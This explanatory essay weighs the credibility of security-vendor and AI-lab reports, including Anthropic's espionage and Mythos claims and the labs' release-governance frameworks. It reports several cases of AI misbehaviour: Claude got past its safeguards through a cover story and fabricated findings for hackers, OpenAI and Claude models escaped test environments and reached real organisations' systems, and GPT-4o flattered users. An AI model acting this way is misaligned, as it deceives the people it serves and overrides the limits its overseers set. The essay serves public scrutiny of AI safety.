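In April 2025 a research group at the MIT Sloan School of Management posted a working paper titled *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025). Its subtitle referred to a time when "80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven". Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Two of the four authors worked at MIT. The other two worked at Safe Security, which sells software for managing cyber risk, and one of them was its co-founder.

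The paper attributed 80.83% of about 2,800 ransomware incidents in 2023 and 2024 to criminals who used AI. It gave little evidence for this, and for most attacks outsiders have no way to tell whether the criminals used AI, so the two decimal places suggest a precision the figure does not have. Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, nevertheless told readers of a trade publication that September that the figure was based on comprehensive, real-world data.

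Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who responds to ransomware attacks, objected to MIT Sloan's AI ransomware study that autumn. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes a passage in which he wrote that any serious response company would say attackers still get in by the same familiar methods, such as using stolen passwords and devices without updates. Marcus Hutchins, another well-known researcher, mocked the paper's methods. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reports that MIT withdrew the paper.

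Beaumont could see the problem without access to the 2,800 incidents because his own cases looked nothing like the paper's description. For about half a year, though, a vendor's statistic had carried more authority because the university's name was attached to it.

### Betting against the company

MedSec, a small security firm, had a much more direct financial interest than Mandiant or CrowdStrike. In 2016 it found weaknesses in pacemakers and implanted defibrillators made by St. Jude Medical. Without first telling the manufacturer, it went to Muddy Waters, an investment firm that bets on share prices falling, and agreed to take a share of the profits. MedSec said it feared that St. Jude would otherwise bury the findings.

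Muddy Waters published its report on August 25, 2016. The firm said attackers could make St. Jude's implants malfunction or drain their batteries by exploiting weaknesses in a bedside transmitter that sends patients' data to their doctors. It withheld the technical details on safety grounds. St. Jude's shares closed about 5% lower that day. The company called the claims false and misleading, and sued.

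Researchers at the University of Michigan soon cast doubt on part of the evidence. Muddy Waters had presented some error messages as signs that an attack had crashed a device, but the researchers got the same messages from a device that was working normally and wasn't connected to a heart. They noted that this did not prove the devices were secure. In October the security firm Bishop Fox confirmed many of MedSec's findings, although it was working for Muddy Waters' side in the lawsuit.

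The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, had no stake in the share price. In January 2017 it confirmed that an attacker could use weaknesses in the transmitter to drain an implant's battery or deliver inappropriate pacing or shocks. It knew of no harm to patients and advised people to keep using the devices. St. Jude released a fix for the transmitter at the same time. That August the FDA approved a software update for about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States.

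St. Jude also had money at stake in its denials, because Abbott, another medical company, had agreed to buy it for $25 billion. In April 2017, after the purchase, the FDA told Abbott that St. Jude had not properly addressed the findings of a 2014 outside security assessment. Anyone who dismissed MedSec because of its motives would have sided with a company that had been warned two years earlier.

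### MeetingTV against Koi Security

The latest of these cases is still in dispute. On December 30, 2025, Koi Security's *DarkSpectre* described a Chinese group that had infected more than 8.8 million people through browser extensions. One of the group's alleged campaigns, which Koi named the Zoom Stealer, collected links, passwords and speakers' details from online meetings. Koi linked it to the group's other activities through an extension called Twitter X Video Downloader.

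Koi published a long list of indicators, including a domain belonging to MeetingTV, an American videoconferencing start-up. It also described Zoomcorder, MeetingTV's recording service, as the operation's "public-facing front". Koi ended the report by recommending Wings, its own product for analysing extensions, and inviting readers to book a demonstration.

Other security vendors copied the indicators into their products, which then blocked MeetingTV's websites. MeetingTV complained, and on February 12 Koi removed the domain. Axios' *Lawsuit accuses AI security company of publishing hallucinated findings* reports that Koi said there was no evidence connecting the domain with the group or its malicious infrastructure. MeetingTV sued Koi on March 18. Palo Alto Networks, a much larger security company, bought Koi in April for hundreds of millions of dollars and became a defendant in May.

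MeetingTV claims that Wings, which uses AI, invented the connection and that nobody at Koi checked it properly. According to SC Media's *Palo Alto Networks and Koi Security sued over alleged AI hallucinations*, MeetingTV also alleges that Koi published the report during the acquisition talks to show off Wings and raise its own price. TechRadar's *'The false attributions were the direct product of Koi’s unsupervised reliance'* reports MeetingTV's further allegations that Koi never contacted it before publishing and that the extension the connection depended on did not exist.

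These allegations remain unproven. Axios found no direct evidence in MeetingTV's court filings that AI had produced the error. Koi's list does include a Firefox add-on whose identifier contains "xtwitterdownloader", which may be the missing extension. But the list gives identifiers without names, so a reader can't confirm the match.

The companies say that research on security threats is protected speech and that the report never accused MeetingTV of being the attacker. Koi also points out that Proofpoint, another vendor, had separately labelled MeetingTV malicious, though MeetingTV's chief executive, Michael Robertson, says that dispute was quickly resolved. In its motion to dismiss, Palo Alto Networks called the report "safety research, not competitive mudslinging", as quoted in CTech's *Palo Alto Networks and Koi Security sued over alleged AI error*.

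Koi's correction establishes that the domain should not have been on the list, but not how the mistake happened or whether the rest of the report is sound. The claim that Koi did not accuse MeetingTV of anything is hard to reconcile with the remark about Zoomcorder, even though Koi called the service legitimate in the same sentence.

A larger company with its own security experts can answer a vendor's report more quickly. In August 2017 DirectDefense, a security company in Denver, warned that a product from its competitor Carbon Black was leaking customers' files. The product could send suspicious files to VirusTotal, a scanning service whose paying users can download what others upload. Carbon Black replied that customers had to turn this feature on and that it warned them of the risk. An independent expert said dozens of other vendors did the same. Krebs on Security, which called the episode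 "security by press release", noted that DirectDefense had not contacted Carbon Black beforehand and that few reporters seemed to have asked.

### What separates the sound reports from the others

These are well-known cases, chosen because someone checked the claims or because something went badly wrong. They are not a basis for estimating how often vendors are right, because they exclude ordinary reports that no one examined.

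| Report | Evidence open to outsiders | Who checked it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant on APT1, 2013 | Over 3,000 indicators, profiles of operators | FBI and US prosecutors | Supported by indictment |
| CrowdStrike on the DNC, 2016 | Indicators, malware samples | Rival vendors, US prosecutors | Supported by indictment |
| CrowdStrike on Ukrainian artillery, 2016 | A published figure for losses | IISS, journalists | Figure corrected after three months |
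| Hold Security on stolen passwords, 2014 | Almost none | One expert, for a newspaper | Data judged authentic, danger unclear |
| Tiversa on LabMD, 2008 onwards | None that others could verify | FTC judge, with a former employee's testimony | Evidence of spread found unreliable |
| Safe Security and MIT on ransomware, 2025 | A percentage, little support for it | Independent researchers | Withdrawn |
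| MedSec and Muddy Waters on St. Jude, 2016 | Demonstrations, with key details withheld | University researchers, FDA | Main weaknesses confirmed, one demonstration doubted |
| DirectDefense on Carbon Black, 2017 | Description of a known feature | Carbon Black, independent expert | Shown to be exaggerated |
| Koi on MeetingTV, 2025 | Long list of indicators | MeetingTV, then Koi itself | Domain removed, lawsuit pending |

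Everyone in the table had a commercial interest, so having one does not distinguish the reports that held up from those that did not. MedSec stood to profit directly from frightening investors, but the regulator still confirmed its main findings. A conflict of interest is a good reason to check a claim more carefully, but it does not show whether the claim is true.

Publishing evidence did not guarantee accuracy either, but it made mistakes easier to find. Koi released a long list of indicators and had to withdraw one, while MedSec and Muddy Waters withheld the most important details and were largely right. MeetingTV could see its own domain on Koi's list, and the IISS could recognise its own data in CrowdStrike's figure, whereas LabMD spent years fighting evidence it could not check.

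The vendors were most reliable about what they observed directly, and went wrong when they interpreted it. CrowdStrike had the infected app but took its figure for howitzer losses from another source. Tiversa did find LabMD's file, but not in the hands of identity thieves. DirectDefense described a real feature but exaggerated its danger. Readers who can't investigate a report can still separate what the vendor observed from its claims about scale or consequences, and trust those claims less.

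Support from someone with different interests best distinguishes the reports that held up from those that did not. US prosecutors and the FDA gained nothing from the success of the vendors they agreed with. But this test is partly circular, because such support is also used to decide which reports were right. It also usually takes months or years to arrive. When Mandiant published its report, readers could judge it only by the evidence and the company's reputation, because the indictment came 15 months later.

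A vendor's willingness to correct mistakes is better evidence that it is honest than that its reports are accurate. CrowdStrike and Koi changed their reports after complaints, while Tiversa defended its story until a former employee contradicted it under oath. Even a prompt correction may not undo the harm. Robertson told Axios that most of the vendors he asked to unblock MeetingTV either did not reply or said their corporate customers would expect the block to stay. In early June 2026, almost four months after Koi removed the domain, some security products still labelled it malicious.

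## AI labs' reports on the dangers of their own models

An AI lab that publishes a warning about its own model is describing a hazard that it built and usually sells, whereas security vendors write about attacks by other people. Most manufacturers would lose business by publishing such a warning, since a carmaker gains nothing by announcing that its brakes fail. But an AI lab's warning may attract customers, because the skill that makes a model dangerous is often the one they want. Both a thief and a bank could use a model that can find hidden flaws in the bank's software.

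Anthropic warns about a model and markets it on the same web page, *Claude Project Glasswing*. There the company says the model has found thousands of unknown flaws in critical software, refers readers to its safety team's technical write-up and lists the price. Some of the company's warnings are based on its records of how people use its models, which outsiders can't see.

### The Frontier Red Team

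Anthropic's Frontier Red Team has explicit instructions to test the company's models and to publicise its findings. It had about 15 researchers when Goldman (2025) profiled it for Fortune in *Inside the Anthropic ‘Red Team’ tasked with breaking its AI models*. They study how someone might misuse a model in biology, hacking and other areas that affect national security, and their results help determine how tightly the company must guard the model.

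In 2025 Anthropic's Red Team was part of the policy division under Jack Clark, one of the company's founders. Anthropic's other safety and security teams reported to its technical leaders, and the equivalent groups at OpenAI and Google DeepMind were also closer to the engineers. That August the Red Team started its own blog and gave its first talk at DEF CON, a large hacker convention. Keane Lucas, a team member, described how Claude had beaten many human competitors in hacking contests but had also failed in some ways, such as by making up the secret codes that contestants must steal to prove they have broken into a system.

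Clark told Goldman that putting the team under policy was a "very intentional decision". He wanted the team to produce evidence to inform the company's choices and public debate, and he hoped that publishing it would draw other people into working on the risks. He also expected the work to lead eventually to "a far larger market for AI systems than exists today", though he said safety was the main purpose.

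There is a good case for this arrangement, because governments can't prepare for a danger they haven't heard of, and a team with a duty to publish may be harder to silence than one that reports only to engineers. But the same duty also rewards findings that attract attention. The team has had reassuring results too, which make less exciting talks. For example, tests with the US Department of Energy found that Anthropic's models could not give away sensitive nuclear information.

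Jen Weedon, who researches red teaming at Columbia University, told Goldman that where a red team sits in an organisation shapes the team's incentives. She thought the Anthropic team's position probably gave the company leverage in Washington and showed how "security and safety talk doubles as strategy". Wendy Anderson, a former Defense Department staffer, said that companies known for safety and transparency help write the rules and get access to the most valuable work. Herb Lin of Stanford University said the real test would be whether Anthropic put its business second when the policy team raised a legitimate national security concern, and that nobody could yet know whether it would.

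Clark also said that scores on the team's hacking tests kept rising, and that nobody could game the tests because they had never appeared on the internet. Keeping the tests secret stops a model from learning the answers in advance, but it also stops outsiders from judging whether the tests are hard enough or resemble real attacks.

### The move to the Anthropic Institute

On March 11, 2026, Anthropic moved the Red Team and the company's researchers on AI's social and economic effects into the new Anthropic Institute. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026) describes the institute as a business unit. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society* puts its staff at around 30. Clark leads the institute as head of public benefit. Anthropic put Sarah Heck in charge of the public policy team, which promotes the company's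 positions on subjects such as export controls.

The people who test the models therefore no longer share a division with the people who lobby. But they still work for the same founder, who reports their findings to the public, and the Institute was hiring staff to "broadcast our work to the world". The mission on Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page also includes prototyping defences against the risks the team identifies, which could leave the team judging its own work.

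The team has also kept a public role in policy. In July 2026 its leader, Logan Graham, called for industry-wide safety standards and warned that models could hack systems, blackmail users and attempt to improve themselves (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic calls for industry-wide AI safety standards*). Calling for rules is different from championing a product, but rules can help a company that already meets them. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had accused Dario Amodei of using safety fears to get rules that would hurt Anthropic's rivals. Amodei called the accusation "an outrageous lie".

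### The November 2025 espionage report

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that Chinese state hackers had used Claude to spy on companies and government agencies. Its Threat Intelligence team, not its Red Team, wrote the report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Threat Intelligence is part of Safeguards, the organisation that builds Claude's defences, so the team was describing a failure of its own department.

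Anthropic said the hackers had targeted about 30 organisations and got into a handful of them. The hackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, and they split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Anthropic believed this was the first documented large-scale attack to run mostly without human intervention. The company banned the accounts and notified the authorities and affected organisations.

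Security researchers were sceptical of Anthropic's 13-page report on cyberattacks automated with Claude and wanted evidence they could check (BleepingComputer, *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt*, 2025). The report named no victims and contained no indicators of compromise for other firms to search for. Anthropic also did not explain how it had traced the hackers to the Chinese state.

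Anthropic also didn't explain how it measured Claude's share of the work. In one of its examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. Measured by time, the person did between 1% and 14% of the work, but those minutes included the decision to go ahead with the attack. The company soon had to correct its public summary, changing "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests, often several per second.

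Some of the dispute was about importance rather than facts. In an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Kevin Beaumont, who also objected to the MIT ransomware paper, said the attackers "aren't inventing something new here". Anthropic itself had written that the attackers relied overwhelmingly on standard, freely available tools, but it thought the attack was new because an AI system ran those tools with so little supervision.

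Parts of the report are poor advertising for Claude. Anthropic admitted that the hackers had got past Claude's training with a simple cover story, and that Claude had exaggerated its findings to them and sometimes made them up, including passwords that didn't work. But Anthropic also defended continuing to sell the model by arguing that defenders need the same abilities, and said its own investigators had used Claude extensively on the case.

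### What has come out since

The details of the campaign still come almost entirely from Anthropic. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues hacking methods, lists the campaign and calls the hackers "likely China nexus". But its entry cites the same source for nearly every method, and the descriptions closely follow Anthropic's. No victim appears to have publicly confirmed the account. The account is plausible because Anthropic could read the hackers' instructions to Claude, but outsiders have not verified the link to China or how autonomously Claude acted.

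Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reported that the method Anthropic had described in 2025 had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. It attributed the earlier campaign to a "suspected" state-sponsored group, a more cautious phrase than Anthropic had used at the time.

The newer report is easier to check. In its account of a Russian espionage group that used Claude against Ukrainian and other European targets, Anthropic named the malicious programs, supplied indicators of compromise, and cited a July report in which Microsoft had described the same way of stealing data and delivering malware. Microsoft sees victims' computers and Anthropic sees conversations with Claude, so when both describe the same operation, they draw on different evidence.

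The frequency of such attacks is less clear. Anthropic said that AI directly carried out or coordinated most of the hacking operations in its September report, but also that it had chosen unusual cases. The threat intelligence company Recorded Future (2026) found that most AI-enabled attacks it observed in the first half of the year used AI to add to existing methods rather than running autonomously. Both could be right, because Recorded Future was describing attacks in general.

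In *Anthropic Against Itself*, the AI policy writer Leicht argues that the company's political activity makes its warnings less believable. Around the time of the espionage report, Anthropic was also supporting California's transparency law, and Clark had spoken of using information about AI systems to argue for further policies. Leicht does not think the company is inventing dangers. He worries that opponents will discount whatever it publishes, which will tempt it to publish something more alarming, which they will discount further. He wants Anthropic to be less politically active so that people will believe it when it has a real emergency to report.

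### Claude Mythos Preview and the charge of marketing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release generally. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claimed that the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

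Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They were to use it to find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic pledged up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $125 per million of output. By October, qualifying security professionals could apply for access to a later version.

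Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* describes Project Glasswing as resting on the "deeply uncomfortable premise" that people can be protected from dangerous models only if somebody builds them first. Other critics doubted the danger itself. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the launch "a fantastic PR move" and said the press had repeated a false claim that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He objected that Anthropic was withholding the details and asking people to trust it. In the Washington Examiner's *Security expert*, an unnamed industry figure who had used Mythos said some public statements "were exaggerated" and described the model as simply better at coding than its predecessors.

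The most detailed accusation is in *Executive Summary for Claude Mythos Project Glasswing* (2026), published on flyingpenguin, a blog hostile to Anthropic. It notes that Anthropic filed to go public on June 1, before independent checks of Mythos were complete, and that several firms trying the model were also Anthropic investors. It also lists researchers who used cheaper models to find the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Niels Provos, who had committed the faulty OpenBSD code in 1998, found that flaw again with models already on sale, and discovered new ones.

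Finding a flaw is easier once someone has announced that it exists. AISLE, a security company, repeated some of Mythos's discoveries with small, cheap models after picking out the relevant code, whereas Anthropic had Mythos search whole programs. Provos's new discoveries are stronger evidence because nobody had told him where to look.

If the critics are right about cheaper models, Anthropic has less reason to charge a high price for Mythos or present it as unique. But its warning would be more urgent, because attackers would already have much of the ability the company was trying to keep from them.

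### The UK government's test

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body with no stake in Anthropic's sales, tested Mythos and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises. Before April 2025, no model could complete any exercise at that level.

Such exercises test one skill at a time, so the Institute had also built a simulated company network in which an attacker must complete 32 steps to take full control. It estimated that this would take people 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos failed a second simulation, of industrial equipment, though it got stuck on the ordinary computers rather than the machinery.

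A month later the Institute tested a newer version, which completed the company network in six of ten attempts and the industrial simulation in three of ten, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did nearly as well. The Institute had estimated in February that models' hacking abilities were doubling every 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that both companies' models had substantially exceeded that pace.

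The programmer Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, took the first test as support for Anthropic's claims. The test is good evidence that Mythos was unusually capable and that the difference from earlier models was more than publicity. But the Institute mostly tested whether the model could break into practice systems, while Anthropic's boldest claims were about unknown flaws in real software.

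The practice networks also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The Institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had network access, but the Institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against well-defended ones.

### How many of the flaws are real?

Anthropic keeps a public count of the flaws that Mythos and its other models find in open-source software, which has code anyone can read and is often maintained by volunteers. The May figures below come from the *Project Glasswing* update (Anthropic, 2026) and *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). The November figures come from the current dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

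| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Fixed, to Anthropic's knowledge | 97 | 629 |

How many of the suspected flaws outsiders have confirmed depends on whether firms engaged by Anthropic count as outsiders. By November, six such security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the flaws and judged 6,009 (94%) to be real. The maintainers, who are independent of Anthropic, had fixed 629. They had responded to 3,635 reports, but a response does not mean that they agreed. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports without having the outside firms check them, and warns that these may include false alarms.

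The 94% figure applies only to the one-sixth of findings that the firms reviewed. Anthropic prioritises the flaws that look most serious, so the rate may differ for the rest. A flaw can also be real even if it hasn't been fixed, because several maintainers told Anthropic that they were overwhelmed, and some asked it to slow down.

Maintainers' experiences have varied. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received five reports. According to Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), one was a real vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug and three were false alarms.

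Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, a company that sells data about software flaws, compared Claude's severity ratings with the maintainers' about five months into the project. Of the flaws both had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. The firms that Anthropic engaged had agreed with only 62.4% of Claude's high and critical ratings in May. Claude therefore seems much better at finding flaws than at judging their severity.

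He also found that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixed flaws, while the detailed list behind it showed 202. Anthropic publishes a coded fingerprint of each finding so that people can later confirm that it has not altered the details, but the fingerprint does not show that the finding is correct.

### How much danger follows

The evidence that Mythos is skilled at hacking is much stronger than the evidence about how much harm such a model would do. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that 126 of the Glasswing findings had entries in the public catalogue of software flaws by July, and that attackers had exploited one of them. Of the 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI, attackers had exploited 14 (1.3%), which is about the usual rate. Garrity concluded that the effect had been "real but modest" and that people had overhyped it.

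These numbers can't settle whether Anthropic's warning was accurate. Anthropic warned about what would happen if attackers had a model like Mythos, whereas Garrity counted flaws that researchers had found and mostly reported to the people who could fix them. If Glasswing works, attackers will probably exploit few of the flaws it finds. Evidence of an attack can also surface long after a flaw becomes public.

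Records of actual misuse bear more directly on the question. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic said that all the misuse it described, apart from one case of illicit copying of a model's abilities, involved models less powerful than Mythos. The attackers still stole large amounts of data. Its Threat Intelligence team also wrote that AI posed a greater risk by speeding up every stage of an attack than by producing new exploits in bulk, the danger Glasswing made famous. Anthropic credited safeguards for the lack of hacking with its strongest models, a claim about its own product that only Anthropic has the records to check.

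### OpenAI's calmer reports

OpenAI has published reports on the misuse of its models since February 2024, when it and Microsoft described five hacking groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. OpenAI said then that its models gave such groups only limited help. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, from October 2025, it said it had acted against more than 40 networks since the reports began, and that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks" rather than gain new abilities from its models.

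Anthropic published its account of an unprecedented AI-run attack about a month later. Each company could see only its own users, so both may have been right, but each conclusion also suited the company that reached it. OpenAI told readers that its popular product was not making hackers much more dangerous, while Anthropic told them that AI had become powerful enough to need the precautions the company was known for. OpenAI's report also included some advertising, in the form of an estimate that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as criminals used it to commit them.

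Reassuring reports need as much checking as alarming ones but may get less. When Anthropic published an alarming report, security researchers demanded its evidence within days. They have less reason to ask how thoroughly a company looked when it says it found little of note.

Both labs later published much less flattering reports. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, which began when several OpenAI models escaped from a sealed test environment. Anthropic then searched its own test records and found that Claude models had reached the internet during hacking tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Its Frontier Red Team published the findings on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*.

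These reports are hard to explain as marketing, even though they also show what the models can do, because customers and regulators learned from them that the labs had lost control of their own tests. OpenAI also named the company its models had attacked, and that company could contradict OpenAI's account. The Red Team's report is the better evidence that a team told to publicise its findings will publish an embarrassing one. It is weaker evidence that the team would have looked for such problems unprompted, since Anthropic began its search only after a competitor had disclosed its own.

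## From safety finding to release decision in AI labs

A safety finding can change a release only if it reaches someone who can delay or stop the release. The labs describe parts of this process in their safety frameworks. OpenAI and Anthropic name the people who decide, while Google DeepMind is less clear about who does.

The labs wrote their own safety rules and can change them. California law and the European Union's code of practice call for written safety rules, but Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote a separate document for regulators. When OpenAI (2026) published its version in May, it said that its voluntary Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher, writing for The Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' safety promises, calls Anthropic's document for regulators significantly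 thinner than its voluntary policy. A lab might therefore break its more detailed voluntary rules and still comply with the ones that regulators enforce.

### OpenAI: the chief executive decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three dangers: help with biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research. For each, OpenAI defines a High level of ability, which requires safeguards before release, and a Critical level, which requires them during development as well. A new model goes through these steps:

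1. Staff run automated tests and put the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, judges whether the model has reached either level. It can first ask for deeper testing, for example by outside experts.
3. If the model has reached a level, staff write a Safeguards Report on how someone could do severe harm with it, how well the protections work and how much risk remains.
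4. The SAG recommends release, asks for more evidence or recommends stronger protections.
5. The chief executive, or someone he designates, accepts or rejects the recommendation.
6. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group depends heavily on the executives it advises. They appoint its members and chair to renewable one-year terms. They can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The company expects the group to make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", so its members have to consider the launch schedule as well as the danger.

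The framework doesn't name the SAG's members. In April 2025 an OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry, that its chair was Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at the company for five years. A former employee told the newsletter that even insiders struggled to find out what OpenAI had promised and who was working on it. The framework now lets employees request a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information.

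The board committee is further from management. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs it, and Sam Altman left it in 2024. Under commitments OpenAI made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025, the committee can halt a release. Kolter told the Associated Press soon afterwards that it could ask for a delay until certain protections were in place, but he would not say whether it had ever done so.

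The committee must also know when to intervene. OpenAI promises it "visibility into processes" and any reports it asks for, but the framework doesn't require the company to bring every release to the committee beforehand. WorldCom's audit committee had a similar weakness because it usually saw only summaries.

### Anthropic: two executives decide

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, the company's specialists assess the risks and draft a Risk Report. Colleagues then examine the report for weaknesses, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The report and the comments go to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the company's plans can go ahead.

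Under the normal procedure, Anthropic's directors learn of the decision after the executives have made it. Only then must the executives send the report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a group of trustees who own no shares in Anthropic and choose some of its directors. The board and the trust also get the internal criticism of the report, which is better than a summary because directors can see what the doubters inside the company thought.

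As an exception, both the board and the LTBT must approve the Risk Report if a major reason for going ahead is the argument that Anthropic's model adds little danger because rivals' models already pose much the same risk. Anthropic could use this argument to justify almost any launch, so it makes sense to require more approvals. But the policy doesn't specify who judges whether the argument was a major reason. If the chief executive and the RSO do, they decide when they need approval from the board and the LTBT.

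Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, so many models come out between them. Its Responsible Scaling Officer still has to approve relevant releases, and the company publishes a separate analysis of any public model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For other models, Anthropic relies partly on earlier work. For example, its summary of the tests on Claude Sonnet 5.5 notes that the model is no more capable than the company's most advanced ones. This saves effort, but a mistake in assessing the strongest model can carry over to the assessments of weaker ones.

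Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) has an unusually broad job. The RSO proposes changes to the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, interprets it, approves decisions under it and receives reports of violations. Staff can also report violations to at least one executive who does not answer to the RSO. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer.

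Anyone who holds both jobs helps lead the research behind the models and then approves their release, which creates a self-review threat. One advantage is that a founder can probably refuse the chief executive more easily than a compliance manager could. The policy has no rule for what happens if the founder and the chief executive disagree.

Anthropic's staff are a further check, because at least 200 of them must see the full Risk Report. Until July, everyone with regular clearance was entitled to see it. Anthropic narrowed the group because some of the information had become too sensitive to share widely in a growing company. The 200-person minimum would have been about 9% of the workforce in late 2025. Other cleared staff get a version with as few deletions as possible.

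### Google DeepMind: no clear power to halt

Google DeepMind's framework is less clear about who decides. The February 2025 version mentioned several internal councils that might review the company's plan for a model with dangerous abilities, but it didn't give any one of them final authority.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has campaigned for a pause in AI development, had seven outside experts grade nine companies for its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). The *Index* found it still unclear which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a release independently of the executives. Reviewers also criticised the lack of an internal or external audit of how the company applies its framework.

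| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the assessment | Staff, no team named | In-house specialists | In-house testers |
| Recommends | SAG | Specialists, after internal criticism | Internal councils |
| Decides | Chief executive or designate | Chief executive and RSO | Unclear |
| Can overrule | Board | Board, with LTBT approval also needed in some cases | Unclear |
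| What the board sees | Processes, plus reports on request | Risk Reports and internal criticism, usually after approval | Unclear |

The Institute gave Anthropic a B for governance and accountability, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C-. These grades also cover other subjects, such as whistleblowing. They are based on evidence up to June 3, 2026, so they do not reflect Anthropic's July revision or OpenAI's summer reorganisation.

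The Institute wants OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the SAG. That would help less if the same leaders still chose the group's members every year, because they could appoint people unlikely to give unwelcome advice.

### Deciding which rules apply

Before anyone weighs a finding, someone has to decide whether the model needs testing and what the framework requires. Gallagher describes a case of each decision, both from February 2026.

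Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that reasons for longer. The new version scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new safety evaluations when an update materially improves performance. A spokesperson first told The Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further evaluations. A week after the update, Google announced Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model all along. Google may well have tested it properly, but outsiders had no results to examine during that week.

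The OpenAI case concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that was the first the company rated High for hacking. Critics argued that this rating also required safeguards against the model itself acting harmfully, and OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that it might not appear to have met this requirement. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods, but the company had no robust test for that ability.

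OpenAI's reading has some support in the framework, whose description of the danger mentions hacking skill combined with long-range autonomy. But the required safeguards listed beside it include no such condition, only protection against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use. The critics' reading is better, though the framework is drafted poorly enough that the dispute is genuine.

A company that can settle disputes over the meaning of its safety policy in its own favour can avoid rejecting its safety team's advice. At Anthropic, interpreting the policy is part of the Responsible Scaling Officer's job. Gallagher points out that no independent body resolves these disputes before a model goes on sale.

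### GPT-4o: the testers' unease

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and endorsed bad ideas so readily that OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In a post on May 2, the company explained what had gone wrong.

The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and so had no score to weigh against the favourable ones. The company released the update because of the positive results and later said this was the wrong decision.

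The favourable results were a poor guide to this fault because people tend to like being flattered. OpenAI had also started training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers, and it thought this had contributed to the problem. It was therefore judging the update partly by user approval, which flattery could increase. Approval also matters commercially, which gives a company a reason to trust it too much.

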